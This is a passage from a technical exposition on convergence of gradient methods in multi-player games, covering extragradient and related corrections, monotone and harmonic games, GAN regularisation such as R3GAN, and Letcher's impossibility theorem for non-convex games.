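Balduzzi and colleagues proposed symplectic gradient adjustment, which corrects only for the rotation. It follows ξ + λAᵀξ, where A is the antisymmetric part of H. In the game xy, this is the same as the consensus rule. In a potential game, A is zero and the rule reduces to ordinary gradient descent, so it moves away from the maximum of −x², as it should. Near a critical point, the adjustment should turn the players towards the point if S, the symmetric part of H, has only positive eigenvalues, and away from it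 if the point is unstable. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the sign of λ at each step to achieve this. In basic experiments with GANs, Letcher and colleagues found the rule competitive with other recent methods. Its guarantees also cover general-sum games.

Competitive gradient descent, which Florian Schäfer and Anima Anandkumar introduced in 2019, treats each step as a small game. Every player chooses a change Δᵢ to its own parameters, taking into account how the other's change will alter its gradient, and pays a cost of ‖Δᵢ‖²/2η for moving. For two players, the equilibrium of this small game is

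Δ₁ = −η(∇₁L₁ + ∇₁₂L₁ Δ₂) and Δ₂ = −η(∇₂L₂ + ∇₂₁L₂ Δ₁)

In the game xy, this is exactly the proximal point step. In general, it requires solving a linear system at every step, which takes more computation than the other corrections but less than the full proximal method.

### Unequal learning rates

A simpler change, letting one player learn faster, doesn't help in the game xy. With step sizes η₁ and η₂, every simultaneous step multiplies areas in the (x, y) plane by 1 + η₁η₂, so the players still spiral outwards.

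It can help when the faster player's own loss pulls it to a best reply. In the earlier example of a local minimax point, player 1 minimises −x² + 5xy − y² and player 2 maximises it. If player 2's steps are γ times as large as player 1's, the Jacobian of the combined step is

- top row: −2 and 5
- bottom row: −5γ and 2γ

Its eigenvalues have positive real parts exactly when γ is above 1. Training therefore spirals outwards when the players use equal step sizes, but if player 2 learns faster and the steps are small enough, it converges to the origin from nearby points. Unequal learning rates have thus changed where training can settle, allowing it to settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium.

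The table compares the rules in the game xy after 1,000 steps of size 0.1 from a distance of 1, with γ and λ also set to 0.1:

| Rule | Extra cost per step | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient | None | 145 |
| Extragradient | One more gradient | 0.007 |
| Optimistic | Storing one gradient | 0.006 |
| Consensus | Second derivatives | 0.007 |
| Symplectic adjustment | Second derivatives | 0.007 |
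| Competitive | A linear system | 0.007 |
| Unequal rates | None | Grows |

### Monotone games

The class where extragradient and optimistic steps have general guarantees is that of monotone games. A game is monotone if, for any two settings θ and φ of all the parameters,

(ξ(θ) − ξ(φ)) · (θ − φ) ≥ 0

For smooth losses, this means that S never has a negative eigenvalue. A two-player zero-sum game is monotone if each player's loss is convex in that player's own parameters, and every smooth market with concave profits is also monotone. The game xy is a borderline case because the left side is always zero.

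If the left side is at least μ‖θ − φ‖² for some positive μ, the game is strongly monotone. It then has at most one equilibrium, and plain gradient steps, if small enough, converge to it geometrically. Some large game-playing systems add penalties to their losses for this reason. Without strong monotonicity, plain steps can circle.

Extragradient converges in monotone games because the distance to equilibrium provides the missing measure of progress. Let θ* be an equilibrium without boundaries, so that ξ(θ*) = 0, and suppose that moving a distance r never changes ξ by more than Lr. Expanding the squared distance after a step gives

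‖θ′ − θ*‖² = ‖θ − θ*‖² − 2η ξ(θ̃) · (θ − θ*) + η²‖ξ(θ̃)‖²

Since θ − θ* equals ηξ(θ) + (θ̃ − θ*), the middle term splits in two. Monotonicity makes ξ(θ̃) · (θ̃ − θ*) at least zero, so dropping it can only increase the right side. What remains rearranges to

‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ*‖² + η²‖ξ(θ̃) − ξ(θ)‖² − η²‖ξ(θ)‖²

The trial step has length η‖ξ(θ)‖, so the gradient changes by at most Lη‖ξ(θ)‖, and

‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ*‖² − η²(1 − η²L²)‖ξ(θ)‖²

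If η is below 1/L, every step brings the players closer to the equilibrium until the gradient is zero. For the game xy, L is 1, and the bound gives the exact factor by which each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium, 1 − η² + η⁴.

Adding up these decreases over t steps shows that at least one step had a gradient no larger than a constant divided by √t. The last iterate achieves the same rate. According to Fasoulakis and colleagues, 1/√t is the best known rate for exploitability that holds across all convex-concave games. Mokhtari and colleagues prove that both rules converge faster, at a geometric rate, in strongly convex-concave games and in unbounded games of the form xᵀBy, where B is an invertible square matrix. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to the game's condition number, which compares its steepest direction with its flattest. Geometric rates also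 exist for ordinary games with finitely many actions, but their constants depend on the payoffs. Whether a geometric rate could depend only on the number of actions is an open question.

### Noisy gradients

The theorems above assume exact gradients, while network training uses a random batch of data at each step. Noise does more damage in a rotating game than in ordinary minimisation. Suppose that every gradient in the game xy includes independent random noise with a mean squared length of σ². Extragradient's average squared distance from the origin then settles at

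σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²)

This is never less than σ², however small the steps are, because shrinking the steps weakens the inward pull as much as it weakens the noise. With a single loss such as x², smaller steps do reduce the final error.

A larger trial step solves the problem in this game. With a trial step of 0.5 and a real step of 0.01, the typical distance falls to about 0.11σ, and smaller real steps reduce it further. Fasoulakis and colleagues note that earlier research used unequal steps successfully with noisy gradients. Their own rule uses multiplicative weights with a large trial step and a small real one. They prove that its last iterate converges geometrically in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, at a rate that depends on the game. In experiments, it matched or beat optimistic gradient steps. It is not a no-regret algorithm, so it lacks the usual guarantee against other opponents.

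Plain gradient steps also tolerate noise in some games that are not strongly monotone. Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games*, study games in which

(ξ(θ) − ξ(φ)) · (θ − φ) ≥ λ‖ξ(θ) − ξ(φ)‖²

for some positive λ. The condition allows infinitely many equilibria. In one example, the players have losses x₁²/2 + x₁x₂ and x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, and every point with x₁ + x₂ = 0 is an equilibrium. With shrinking steps and noise that never dies out, the average squared gradient falls at least as fast as log(t)/t^(1/3). The game xy fails the condition, because the left side is zero and the right side is not.

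### Learning from payoffs alone

A player in a real game may see only the payoff of the action it took, not a gradient, which is called bandit feedback. Convergence is slower in this setting because the player must keep trying actions to learn their payoffs, and those trials disturb the strategy that is supposed to converge. For zero-sum games with finitely many actions, guarantees for the last iterate's exploitability improved from about t^(−1/8) in 2023 to t^(−1/4) in 2026. A lower bound rules out anything faster than t^(−1/3).

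*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that converges at a rate of t^(−1/4) when each player chooses from a bounded convex set, such as a range of prices. Neither player needs to know anything about the other's options. The method runs an averaging algorithm in the background and has each player use a strategy close to the running average, so the last iterate stays close to the average.

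The rate improves if players can also see each other's actions, as in self-play. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, proves a bound of √(d/t) for d actions per player, up to logarithms, and no method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an exploitability of 0.01 with ten actions takes about 100,000 rounds, compared with 100 million under the previous best bound. But the constants are large. With two actions and 90 per cent confidence, the algorithm's first phase lasts at least 3.9 million rounds and only lowers the guaranteed exploitability from 2 to 1.

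### Regret matching and games with more players

Poker programs commonly use regret matching. Each player records how much better each action would have done than the player's actual play, and favours the actions with the largest totals. The standard guarantee covers only the average strategy, and the last iterate of common versions can fail to converge even with three actions per player. One recent version with a trial step had converged geometrically in experiments, but nobody had explained why. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) traces this to the step size, the inverse of the length of the vector of accumulated regrets. Li and Huang prove that this length stops growing, so the step size settles at a positive value.

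The last iterate then converges to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Li and Huang prove a geometric rate only near a unique equilibrium and only if the final step size is small enough for the game's payoffs. They could check the step-size condition in 184 of 216 random games, and it held in all 184.

Most of these results concern two players with opposed interests. Harmonic games extend the idea of conflict to any number of players. In a harmonic game, every player's actions can be given fixed positive weights so that, from any combination of actions, the weighted gains and losses from all possible one-player changes add up to zero. These games include every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, but they need not be zero-sum or monotone. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld,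 Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves that optimistic and extragradient versions of "follow the regularized leader" converge geometrically in these games under a mild extra condition. The ordinary version moves away from equilibrium, at least when the players interact in pairs.

### The Minty condition

The convergence proof for extragradient used monotonicity only once, to show that ξ(θ̃) · (θ̃ − θ*) is not negative. It therefore works in any game with a point θ* such that

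ξ(θ) · (θ − θ*) ≥ 0 for every θ

This is the Minty condition, which means that, to first order, a small gradient step from any point never leads away from θ*. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) used a related condition, coherence, to prove last-iterate convergence for some games that are not convex-concave. The last iterate matters more in such games because averaging strategies is no longer guaranteed to work.

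Under the Minty condition, extragradient needs a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε to reach accuracy ε. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition*, reduced this to a power of log(1/ε). Their algorithm works on a bounded convex set of strategies and keeps an ellipsoid that contains every point satisfying the condition. At each round it does the following:

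- It checks whether the centre of the ellipsoid is already an approximate solution, meaning that no move within the set improves the players' losses by more than ε to first order.
- If not, it takes a trial gradient step from the centre and calculates the gradient there.
- That gradient defines a plane with every point satisfying the condition on one side and the centre strictly on the other. The algorithm discards the centre's side and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid.

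The volume shrinks geometrically, but the points satisfying the condition stay some distance inside, so the volume can't shrink forever and the search must end at a solution. Without the trial step, the method fails, as plain gradient descent does. When each player's loss is convex in its own strategy, the solution is an approximate Nash equilibrium. This result gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for harmonic games.

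Checking whether a game satisfies the Minty condition is intractable in general. The algorithm can run without this check, because a failed search produces a short proof that the condition does not hold. The algorithm is unsuitable for neural networks, since describing an ellipsoid in a million dimensions requires about a trillion numbers.

| Assumption | Method | Last-iterate guarantee |
|---|---|---|
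| Strongly monotone | Plain gradient | Geometric |
| Monotone | Extragradient, optimistic | 1/√t |
| Co-coercive, noisy | Plain gradient | log(t)/t^(1/3), squared gradient |
| Harmonic | Optimistic, extragradient | Geometric |
| Zero-sum, actions observed | Zhang's phased weights | √(d/t) |
| Zero-sum, own payoff only | Running average | t^(−1/4) |
| Minty condition | Ellipsoid with trial step | Time polynomial in log(1/ε) |

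Neural networks usually meet none of these assumptions, and Letcher built a game with non-convex losses in which all the gradient rules above fail.

### Damping the discriminator

In image generation, the correction that has stayed in use changes the discriminator's loss instead of the update rule. The Dirac-GAN, a two-parameter GAN from Mescheder and colleagues, shows how it works. All the real data is at 0, the generator outputs θ, and the discriminator gives a point x the score ψx. Ordinary training circles the equilibrium at θ = ψ = 0 because nothing flattens the discriminator's slope when the generator matches the data.

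Mescheder and colleagues add friction by charging the discriminator (γ/2)ψ², a penalty on its slope. Near the equilibrium, the generator's output then behaves like a weight on a spring in a thick liquid:

θ″ = −θ/4 − γθ′

where the primes are rates of change over time. The Jacobian's eigenvalues are γ/2 ± ½√(γ² − 1), which have positive real parts for every positive γ. Below γ = 1 the players spiral in, and above it they approach without circling. These are the steps needed for a thousandfold reduction near the equilibrium, with the best step size for each penalty:

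| Penalty γ | Steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never converges |
| 0.1 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,400 |

A weak penalty leaves too much rotation, and a strong one keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator barely moves.

Some other popular remedies fail on this example. Wasserstein GANs limit how steep the discriminator can be, but the best slope still jumps from −1 to 1 when the generator crosses the data, and the discriminator can't keep up with that jump in a fixed number of steps. The common variant WGAN-GP penalises slopes that differ from 1, which keeps the discriminator tilted even when the generator matches the data. Giving the discriminator a faster learning rate also didn't help with the original loss. Adding random noise to the real and generated data does work, because it makes them overlap, and a steep discriminator then makes mistakes that greatly increase its loss.

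For networks, the same idea gives two penalties:

R₁ = (γ/2) E‖∇ₓD(x)‖² over real images

R₂ = (γ/2) E‖∇ₓD(x)‖² over generated images

Mescheder and colleagues prove that gradient training with either penalty converges geometrically from any starting point close enough to the equilibrium. The result holds even when the data lie on a thin surface, the case where unpenalised training can fail. They assume that the generator can match the data perfectly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation. They don't show how close to the equilibrium training must start.

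In tests on four two-dimensional data sets, the penalties did only slightly better than unpenalised training. The difference was larger on images. Without a penalty, training on photographs from 1,000 classes and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels quickly collapsed to a few outputs, while the R₁ penalty kept it stable.

### R3GAN

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that R₁ alone, though enough for the local theorem, can fail to keep training stable. They trained small networks on Stacked MNIST, which has 1,000 kinds of image made from handwritten digits. With only R₁, training diverged early at every penalty strength they tried from 0.1 to 100, and the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. Early in training, generated images are far from real ones, so a penalty at the real images does little to control the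 discriminator elsewhere. With both R₁ and R₂, training was stable.

Their model, R3GAN, combines these penalties with a "relativistic" loss, which scores each generated image against a real one:

E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))], where f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

The generator lowers this value and the discriminator raises it. Under the original loss, a generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake, even if it neglects some kinds of image. The relativistic loss makes the discriminator keep a boundary near every real image. With both penalties, a generator trained with the relativistic loss produced all 1,000 kinds of image in Stacked MNIST, while one trained with the original loss produced 693. Huang and colleagues prove that training with the relativistic loss can fail to converge without a penalty and that it converges locally with either one.

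Huang and colleagues then rebuilt StyleGAN2, a leading GAN from 2019, and measured the effect of each change on 256 × 256 photographs of faces. They used the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better. StyleGAN2 scored 7.52, and removing its many special-purpose tricks raised this to 12.46. The new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and modern network designs then lowered it to 7.05, so most of the measured gain came from the architecture. They argue that the stable loss made the new architecture possible, but they did not train the final architecture with the old loss in this comparison.

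Longer training gave these scores:

| Data set | R3GAN | Best diffusion model compared | StyleGAN-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | 4.98 | 2.19 |
| Faces, 64 × 64 | 1.95 | 2.39 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.48 | 1.85 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 1.27 | 2.87 | 1.10 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | 2.23 | 1.52 |

R3GAN runs its network once per image, while the diffusion models need dozens of runs or more. StyleGAN-XL's lower scores are hard to interpret because its discriminator includes a classifier trained on ImageNet, and FID also relies on one. R3GAN's images were slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models on ImageNet at 64 × 64. Huang and colleagues did not test it on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text. FID evaluates only the generator, so it doesn't directly measure whether training reached an equilibrium.

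### Adversarial training in 2026

Adversarial training is now often the last stage of a longer process. A diffusion model produces good results slowly, so designers train a "student" network to turn noise into a finished result in one step. If the student is trained to minimise squared error, it learns to produce an average of the plausible results, which looks blurred or sounds dull. A discriminator can tell such averages from real data, and training against it restores the detail. The review *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes many versions of this method for images and video. The discriminator compares the student's output with real data in some versions and with the original diffusion model's output in others.

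*Stable Audio 3* (2026) applies the method to sound, using a relativistic discriminator that receives pairs of real and generated clips with the same text description. Because the discriminator compares the student's clips with real recordings, the quality of the original model doesn't limit the student. For video, *One-Forcing* (2026) describes a series of methods that reduce generation to one or a few steps, some of which produce frames fast enough for live streaming.

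Adversarial training can still be unstable. *AAD-1* (2026), which generates video in sequence, one step at a time, first trains the student model to match the original model's distribution before adding the discriminator, because adversarial training was unstable without this warm-up. Its discriminator also evaluates the whole video at once, because earlier designs could lose motion.

The local convergence theorems require both players to start near the equilibrium. A warm-up brings the generator closer to the data, which resembles this condition, but a good generator doesn't guarantee that the discriminator is near the equilibrium too.

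## Non-convex losses: stopping at the wrong point or never stopping

The guarantees for monotone games do not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Without convexity, gradient steps can settle at a point where one player could lower its loss by changing only its own parameters, or move away from an equilibrium after starting very close to it. In some games they never settle, even with extragradient and the other corrections.

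### Attractors that are not equilibria

Whether a critical point is a local Nash equilibrium depends only on the diagonal blocks of the game Jacobian, while whether it attracts gradient steps depends on the whole matrix. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, show how far the two can disagree, using games in which each player controls one number. If the Jacobian has the top row a, b and the bottom row c, d, then a critical point

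- is a strict local Nash equilibrium if a > 0 and d > 0
- attracts nearby players, for small enough steps, if a + d > 0 and ad − bc > 0

A point can therefore attract the players even when d is negative. Suppose player 1 minimises x² + 2xy + y²/2 and player 2 maximises it. At the origin, the Jacobian is

- top row: 2 and 2
- bottom row: −2 and −1

The eigenvalues are about 0.5 ± 1.32i, so the players spiral in to the origin. But with x fixed at 0, y = 0 is player 2's worst choice, because moving y in either direction would raise the value. Player 2 stays there only because player 1 responds. Player 1's best reply to y is x = −y, which lowers the value to −y²/2, and player 2's gradient then points back towards 0.

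This origin is not a local minimax point either, because player 2 is not making a best reply. It would be a solution if player 2 moved first, but Jin and colleagues proposed the opposite order for GANs.

The game is also a smooth market, and Balduzzi and colleagues proved that in smooth markets the strict local equilibria are exactly the attracting points. Their theorem uses a stricter definition of attraction, which requires that the symmetric part S have only positive eigenvalues and that the distance to the point shrink at every instant. Here S has eigenvalues 2 and −1, so players who start in some directions from the point move away before they spiral in.

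### Equilibria that gradient steps avoid

The opposite failure needs some shared interest. Suppose both players have the loss x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2. With y fixed at 0, player 1 does best at x = 0, and the same holds for player 2, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium. The Jacobian is

- top row: 1 and 2
- bottom row: 2 and 1

Its eigenvalues are 3 and −1. The eigenvalue −1 corresponds to the direction in which x rises and y falls by the same amount. At (t, −t) both losses are −t², so both players gain if they move in this direction together. An equilibrium only rules out gains from one player moving alone, but simultaneous steps move both players at once. With steps of 0.1, any displacement in this direction grows by 10 per cent per step, so players who start at (0.01, 0) are near (0.59, −0.59) after 50 steps. Only players who start exactly on the line x = y reach the equilibrium.

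Mazumdar and colleagues call such a point a strict saddle, where some eigenvalues of the Jacobian have negative real parts and the rest have positive ones. They prove that with small enough learning rates, the starting points that lead to strict saddles have zero total volume. Players who start at random therefore almost surely miss such an equilibrium, even if they start inside a tiny ball around it. Near the saddle, the points that converge to it form a surface with fewer dimensions than the parameter space, like the line x = y in the example. A small gradient step is invertible, so it cannot squeeze a region with positive volume onto that surface. Noisy gradients do not change the result, as long as the noise pushes in every direction.

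Which failures are possible depends on the class of game. The table covers equilibria that pass the strict second-derivative test:

| Game | Can steps avoid an equilibrium? | Can a non-equilibrium attract? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | No | Yes |
| Potential | Yes | No |
| General-sum | Yes | Yes |

In a two-player zero-sum game, S contains only the players' own curvature, which is positive at such an equilibrium, so the equilibrium always attracts. In a potential game, H is symmetric, so all its eigenvalues are positive at an attracting point, and each player's own curvature is positive too. Failing to converge to one equilibrium may do no harm in a potential game, because players who converge reach a local minimum of the common function, which is a local Nash equilibrium. In a general-sum game, the players may have no other point to converge to.

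### Linear-quadratic games

To see how common avoided equilibria are, Mazumdar and colleagues turned to linear-quadratic games, a benchmark from control theory in which several controllers act on the same system. In their version, the state z is a pair of numbers that changes according to

z(t+1) = Az(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t)

Player i chooses the control uᵢ = −Kᵢz, and learning adjusts the two numbers in Kᵢ. The player's loss adds up quadratic costs for the state and for its own control over all time steps. Each player learns by policy gradient, which is gradient descent on the parameters of a policy, the rule that turns states into actions.

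With a single player, policy gradient converges to the best controller. Zero-sum versions also have global guarantees. For example, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves convergence to a Nash equilibrium when the players update in sequence and the leader uses a rescaled gradient.

Mazumdar and colleagues tested general-sum games. They fixed player 1's costs and tried many values of two numbers, q and r, that set player 2's costs for the state and for control. For each setting they did the following:

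- They drew 1,000 random matrices A, with entries between 0 and 1.
- They computed an equilibrium of each game by solving the equations that define it.
- They calculated the Jacobian there and checked whether the equilibrium was a strict saddle.

At every setting of q and r, at least 5 per cent of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient avoids, and at the worst setting about 25 per cent did.

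*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, a follow-up by Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), also varied the first entry of B₂, b, from −0.5 to 0.5. It found no affected games with q = 0.01 and r = 0.1. This is hard to reconcile with the 5 per cent minimum, which came from games with b = 0 and a similar range of costs. The shares also depend on how the experimenters drew the games, and a linear-quadratic game can have several equilibria, so some affected games might have another equilibrium that attracts the learners. The experiments show that avoided equilibria are easy to find in a standard benchmark, but they do not estimate how often such equilibria occur in practice.

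The follow-up also proves that policy gradient in these games can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, because every critical point is one. With the other players fixed, each player faces a single-player control problem, in which a zero gradient means that the controller is optimal. If a game has only one equilibrium and the players avoid it, they never converge.

In two such games, the players started within 0.25 of the equilibrium and took steps of 0.05. They moved away and ended up on the same cycle from different starting points. In one game, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium were 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06, so the players moved away much more slowly than they had initially approached in the other directions. Their average strategies over time did not approach the equilibrium either.

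### Attractors that contain no critical point

The corrected rules can also end on a cycle. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, study zero-sum games with noisy gradients and steps that shrink during training, a standard way to average out noise. The length of extragradient's trial step is proportional to the step size η, so as η shrinks, the gradient at the trial point approaches the current one, and extragradient follows the same path as continuous gradient descent-ascent. The same is true of the proximal point method, optimistic steps, alternating updates and methods that estimate gradients from the loss values alone.

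In the game xy, the continuous path is a circle, so even a tiny correction determines where the players end up. Most games are less finely balanced, and they often have attractors, which are sets that draw in every path that starts nearby. Hsieh and colleagues prove that if any of these methods starts close enough to an attractor and takes small enough steps, it converges to the attractor with probability as close to 1 as desired. An attractor can be a cycle with no critical point on it.

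A small change to the game xy produces one. Let player 1 minimise, and player 2 maximise,

xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

for a small positive ε. In continuous time,

d/dt ½(x² + y²) = ε(y² − y⁴)

On a circle of radius r, the average of y² is r²/2 and the average of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8. These averages cancel when r² = 4/3. Inside that circle the players drift outwards, and outside it they drift inwards, so they end up circling the origin at a distance of about 1.15. The origin is the only critical point, and it repels them.

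Extragradient with a fixed step size larger than ε escapes this cycle because its inward pull outweighs the outward drift. But it converges to the origin, where player 2 is at its worst choice. Hsieh and colleagues found that Adam and consensus optimization also stopped at the origin, while the other second-derivative methods they tested stayed on the cycle.

In the second example from Hsieh and colleagues, a stable critical point near (0.08, 0.4) lies inside two cycles. The inner cycle repels the players and the outer one attracts them, so players who start outside the inner cycle cannot reach the critical point, and noise can push out those who start inside it. Every method they tried, including Adam, failed to find it. Averaging the positions over time produced a single point, but that point was not critical. The critical point is not a local Nash equilibrium, because the payoff that player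 2 maximises curves upwards there, with a second derivative of about 0.37, although Hsieh and colleagues treat it as the solution that the methods should have found.

### Letcher's impossibility theorem

Letcher proved that no algorithm meeting two modest requirements can avoid all of these failures. The proof applies to any algorithm, deterministic or random, that computes the next parameters from the earlier ones.

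The first requirement is to be "reasonable", which has two parts:

- The algorithm stops only at critical points. Anywhere else, some player could still lower its loss by following its gradient.
- The algorithm almost never converges to a strict maximum, given suitable settings such as a small learning rate. A strict maximum is a critical point where all the eigenvalues of S are negative, which means that every player's own loss is at a local peak.

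The second is to be "global". A global algorithm, again with suitable settings, keeps the parameters bounded and converges from any starting point in every game that meets three conditions. Every player's loss must be coercive, meaning that it grows without limit as the parameters do. The losses must also be analytic, and the Jacobian must be invertible at every critical point. Gradient descent on a single loss is both reasonable and global.

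Letcher's counterexample has two players, who control one number each:

L₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + g

L₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − g

where g = ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)]. The highest powers make both losses coercive. The terms −x²/2 and −y²/2 put both players at a peak at the origin, and the opposing xy terms keep the two gradients from being zero together anywhere else. The origin is therefore the only critical point, and it is a strict maximum. This leaves an algorithm four possible outcomes:

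| Outcome | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|
| The parameters grow without limit and both losses become infinite | Global |
| The parameters converge to the strict maximum | Reasonable |
| The parameters converge to a point that is not critical | Reasonable |
| The parameters stay bounded but never converge | Global |

No algorithm can be both reasonable and global. This problem cannot arise with a single coercive loss, because such a loss always has a lowest point, and that point is critical. Two coercive losses each have a lowest point, but the two points need not coincide. The game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, since any such equilibrium would have to be a critical point. Letcher notes that the theorem has more to do with games that have no satisfactory outcome than with the weaknesses of particular algorithms, and suggests that endless cycling may be the least bad of the four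 outcomes.

Letcher tested the existing gradient rules in this game with a learning rate of 0.01 and random starting points. All 1,000 runs cycled.

### A zero-sum game that can be worked by hand

For a proof that the existing rules cycle, Letcher used a simpler zero-sum game:

L₁ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4 and L₂ = −L₁

The simultaneous gradient is

ξ = (y − x + x³, −x − y + y³)

The two parts are both zero only at the origin. The game looks the same after a quarter turn, so it is enough to check points where x and y are not negative. If y is positive, the second part is zero only if y³ = x + y, which makes y at least 1. The first part is then at least 1 − x + x³, which is positive when x is not negative. If y is 0, the second part is zero only if x is also 0.

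The Jacobian at the origin is

- top row: −1 and 1
- bottom row: −1 and −1

Its eigenvalues are −1 ± i, and both eigenvalues of S are −1. The origin is a strict maximum, and gradient steps spiral away from it. They do not go far, because in continuous time

d/dt ½(x² + y²) = x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴

This is positive at distances between 0 and 1 from the origin and negative at distances above √2, so the players are trapped in the ring between distances 1 and √2. They always turn anticlockwise there, and the ring contains no critical point, so they circle forever.

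Letcher proves that ten gradient rules also almost surely stay bounded and never converge if the learning rate and any correction strength are small enough. The rules include alternating, extragradient, optimistic, consensus, symplectic and competitive steps, and two rules in which each player anticipates how its own move will change the other's next step. As in the continuous argument, each step moves the players toward the origin when they are far from it and away from it when they are near. Larger settings can change the outcome but don't improve it. For example, consensus optimization can converge to the strict maximum, and extragradient can stop at a point that is not critical.

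### Tiny regions of attraction

Both of Letcher's games lack a good point to converge to, but Letcher shows that adding one need not solve the problem. He changes the losses of the coercive game inside a small circle around the origin so that the origin becomes a strict minimum, where both eigenvalues of S are positive. The origin is then a strict local Nash equilibrium that attracts nearby players, and it is still the only critical point. The gradients outside the circle stay the same.

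A reasonable algorithm almost never converges to the origin in the unchanged game, so most of its runs stay some distance away. If the circle is smaller than that distance, those runs never enter it and proceed as they would in the unchanged game. For any algorithm, any bounded distribution of starting points and any probability below 1, Letcher can choose a circle small enough that the algorithm fails with at least that probability.

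The theorem shows that the existence of an attracting equilibrium does not guarantee that players will find one. Letcher picks the game after seeing the algorithm and its starting points, so the theorem does not provide a single game that defeats every algorithm with high probability.

### Why no measure of progress exists

When Schäfer and Anandkumar introduced competitive gradient descent, they said that the lack of a measure of progress was a major obstacle to proving convergence in non-convex games. Letcher's games show that this obstacle cannot be removed, at least for a method meant to work in every game.

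Suppose an algorithm moves the parameters from θ to F(θ), where F is continuous. A measure of progress is a continuous function M, with a lower limit, that falls at every step unless the algorithm has stopped. If a reasonable algorithm stays bounded in either of the two games, such a function leads to a contradiction:

1. Since the parameters stay bounded, they come arbitrarily close to some point p infinitely often.
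2. The values of M keep falling but have a lower limit, so they approach some number m. By continuity, both M(p) and M(F(p)) equal m.
3. M does not fall at p, so the algorithm must stop there. A reasonable algorithm stops only at critical points, so p is the strict maximum.
4. This holds for every such p, so the parameters converge to the strict maximum, which a reasonable algorithm almost never does.

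In the zero-sum game, players who circle keep returning close to earlier positions, but a quantity that falls at every step cannot return to its earlier values.

Some classes of games still have a measure of progress. In strictly convex games, for instance, the length of the simultaneous gradient decreases at every step if the steps are small enough.

### From constructed games to networks in use

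Letcher, like Hsieh and colleagues, deliberately constructed games in which learning fails, without claiming that GANs fail for the same reasons. Letcher leaves open whether such cycles occur in the high-dimensional games that practitioners care about. Hsieh and colleagues do not suggest that existing methods always fail or that spurious attractors are the main cause of failed GAN training. Failure had to be possible in some games, because every continuous dynamical system is simultaneous gradient descent in some differentiable game. Letcher's stronger result is that failure persists in smooth markets and zero-sum games, which are much narrower classes.

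Berard and colleagues found small gradients in image networks at mostly stable points that were not local Nash equilibria. This fits stopping at the wrong point better than endless cycling, because the gradients would not shrink to zero on a cycle without critical points.

Later theory has identified conditions under which networks do reach an equilibrium. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, note that simple gradient methods often converge in practice, even when the losses are not convex. They study zero-sum games whose loss is not convex-concave in the networks' parameters but is convex-concave in the functions the networks compute. They prove that alternating gradient steps reach a Nash equilibrium in games between two-layer networks if the networks are wide enough and the starting parameters are suitable.

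The proof shows that such games are likely to meet the two-sided Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. For a single loss f with lowest value f*, the PL condition is

‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(θ) − f*)

for some positive μ. The gradient can then be zero only where the loss is as low as possible. The two-sided version requires this of each player's loss while the other player stays fixed. Letcher's zero-sum game violates the condition at the origin. With y fixed at 0, player 1's gradient there is zero, but moving x to 1 would lower its loss from 0 to −¼.

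*Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (2026) extends this approach to general-sum games with n players. The PL condition alone does not guarantee that simultaneous gradient descent converges in such games. For example, two players who share the loss x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2 both satisfy the condition, but gradient descent moves away from the equilibrium from almost every starting point.

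The positive result for networks shows that a loss that is non-convex in the parameters does not by itself prevent convergence. But the result applies to two-layer networks that are wide enough, while image generators and game-playing agents have many layers. It is still unknown whether the large networks used in practice meet a similar condition.

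## How much computation finding an equilibrium takes

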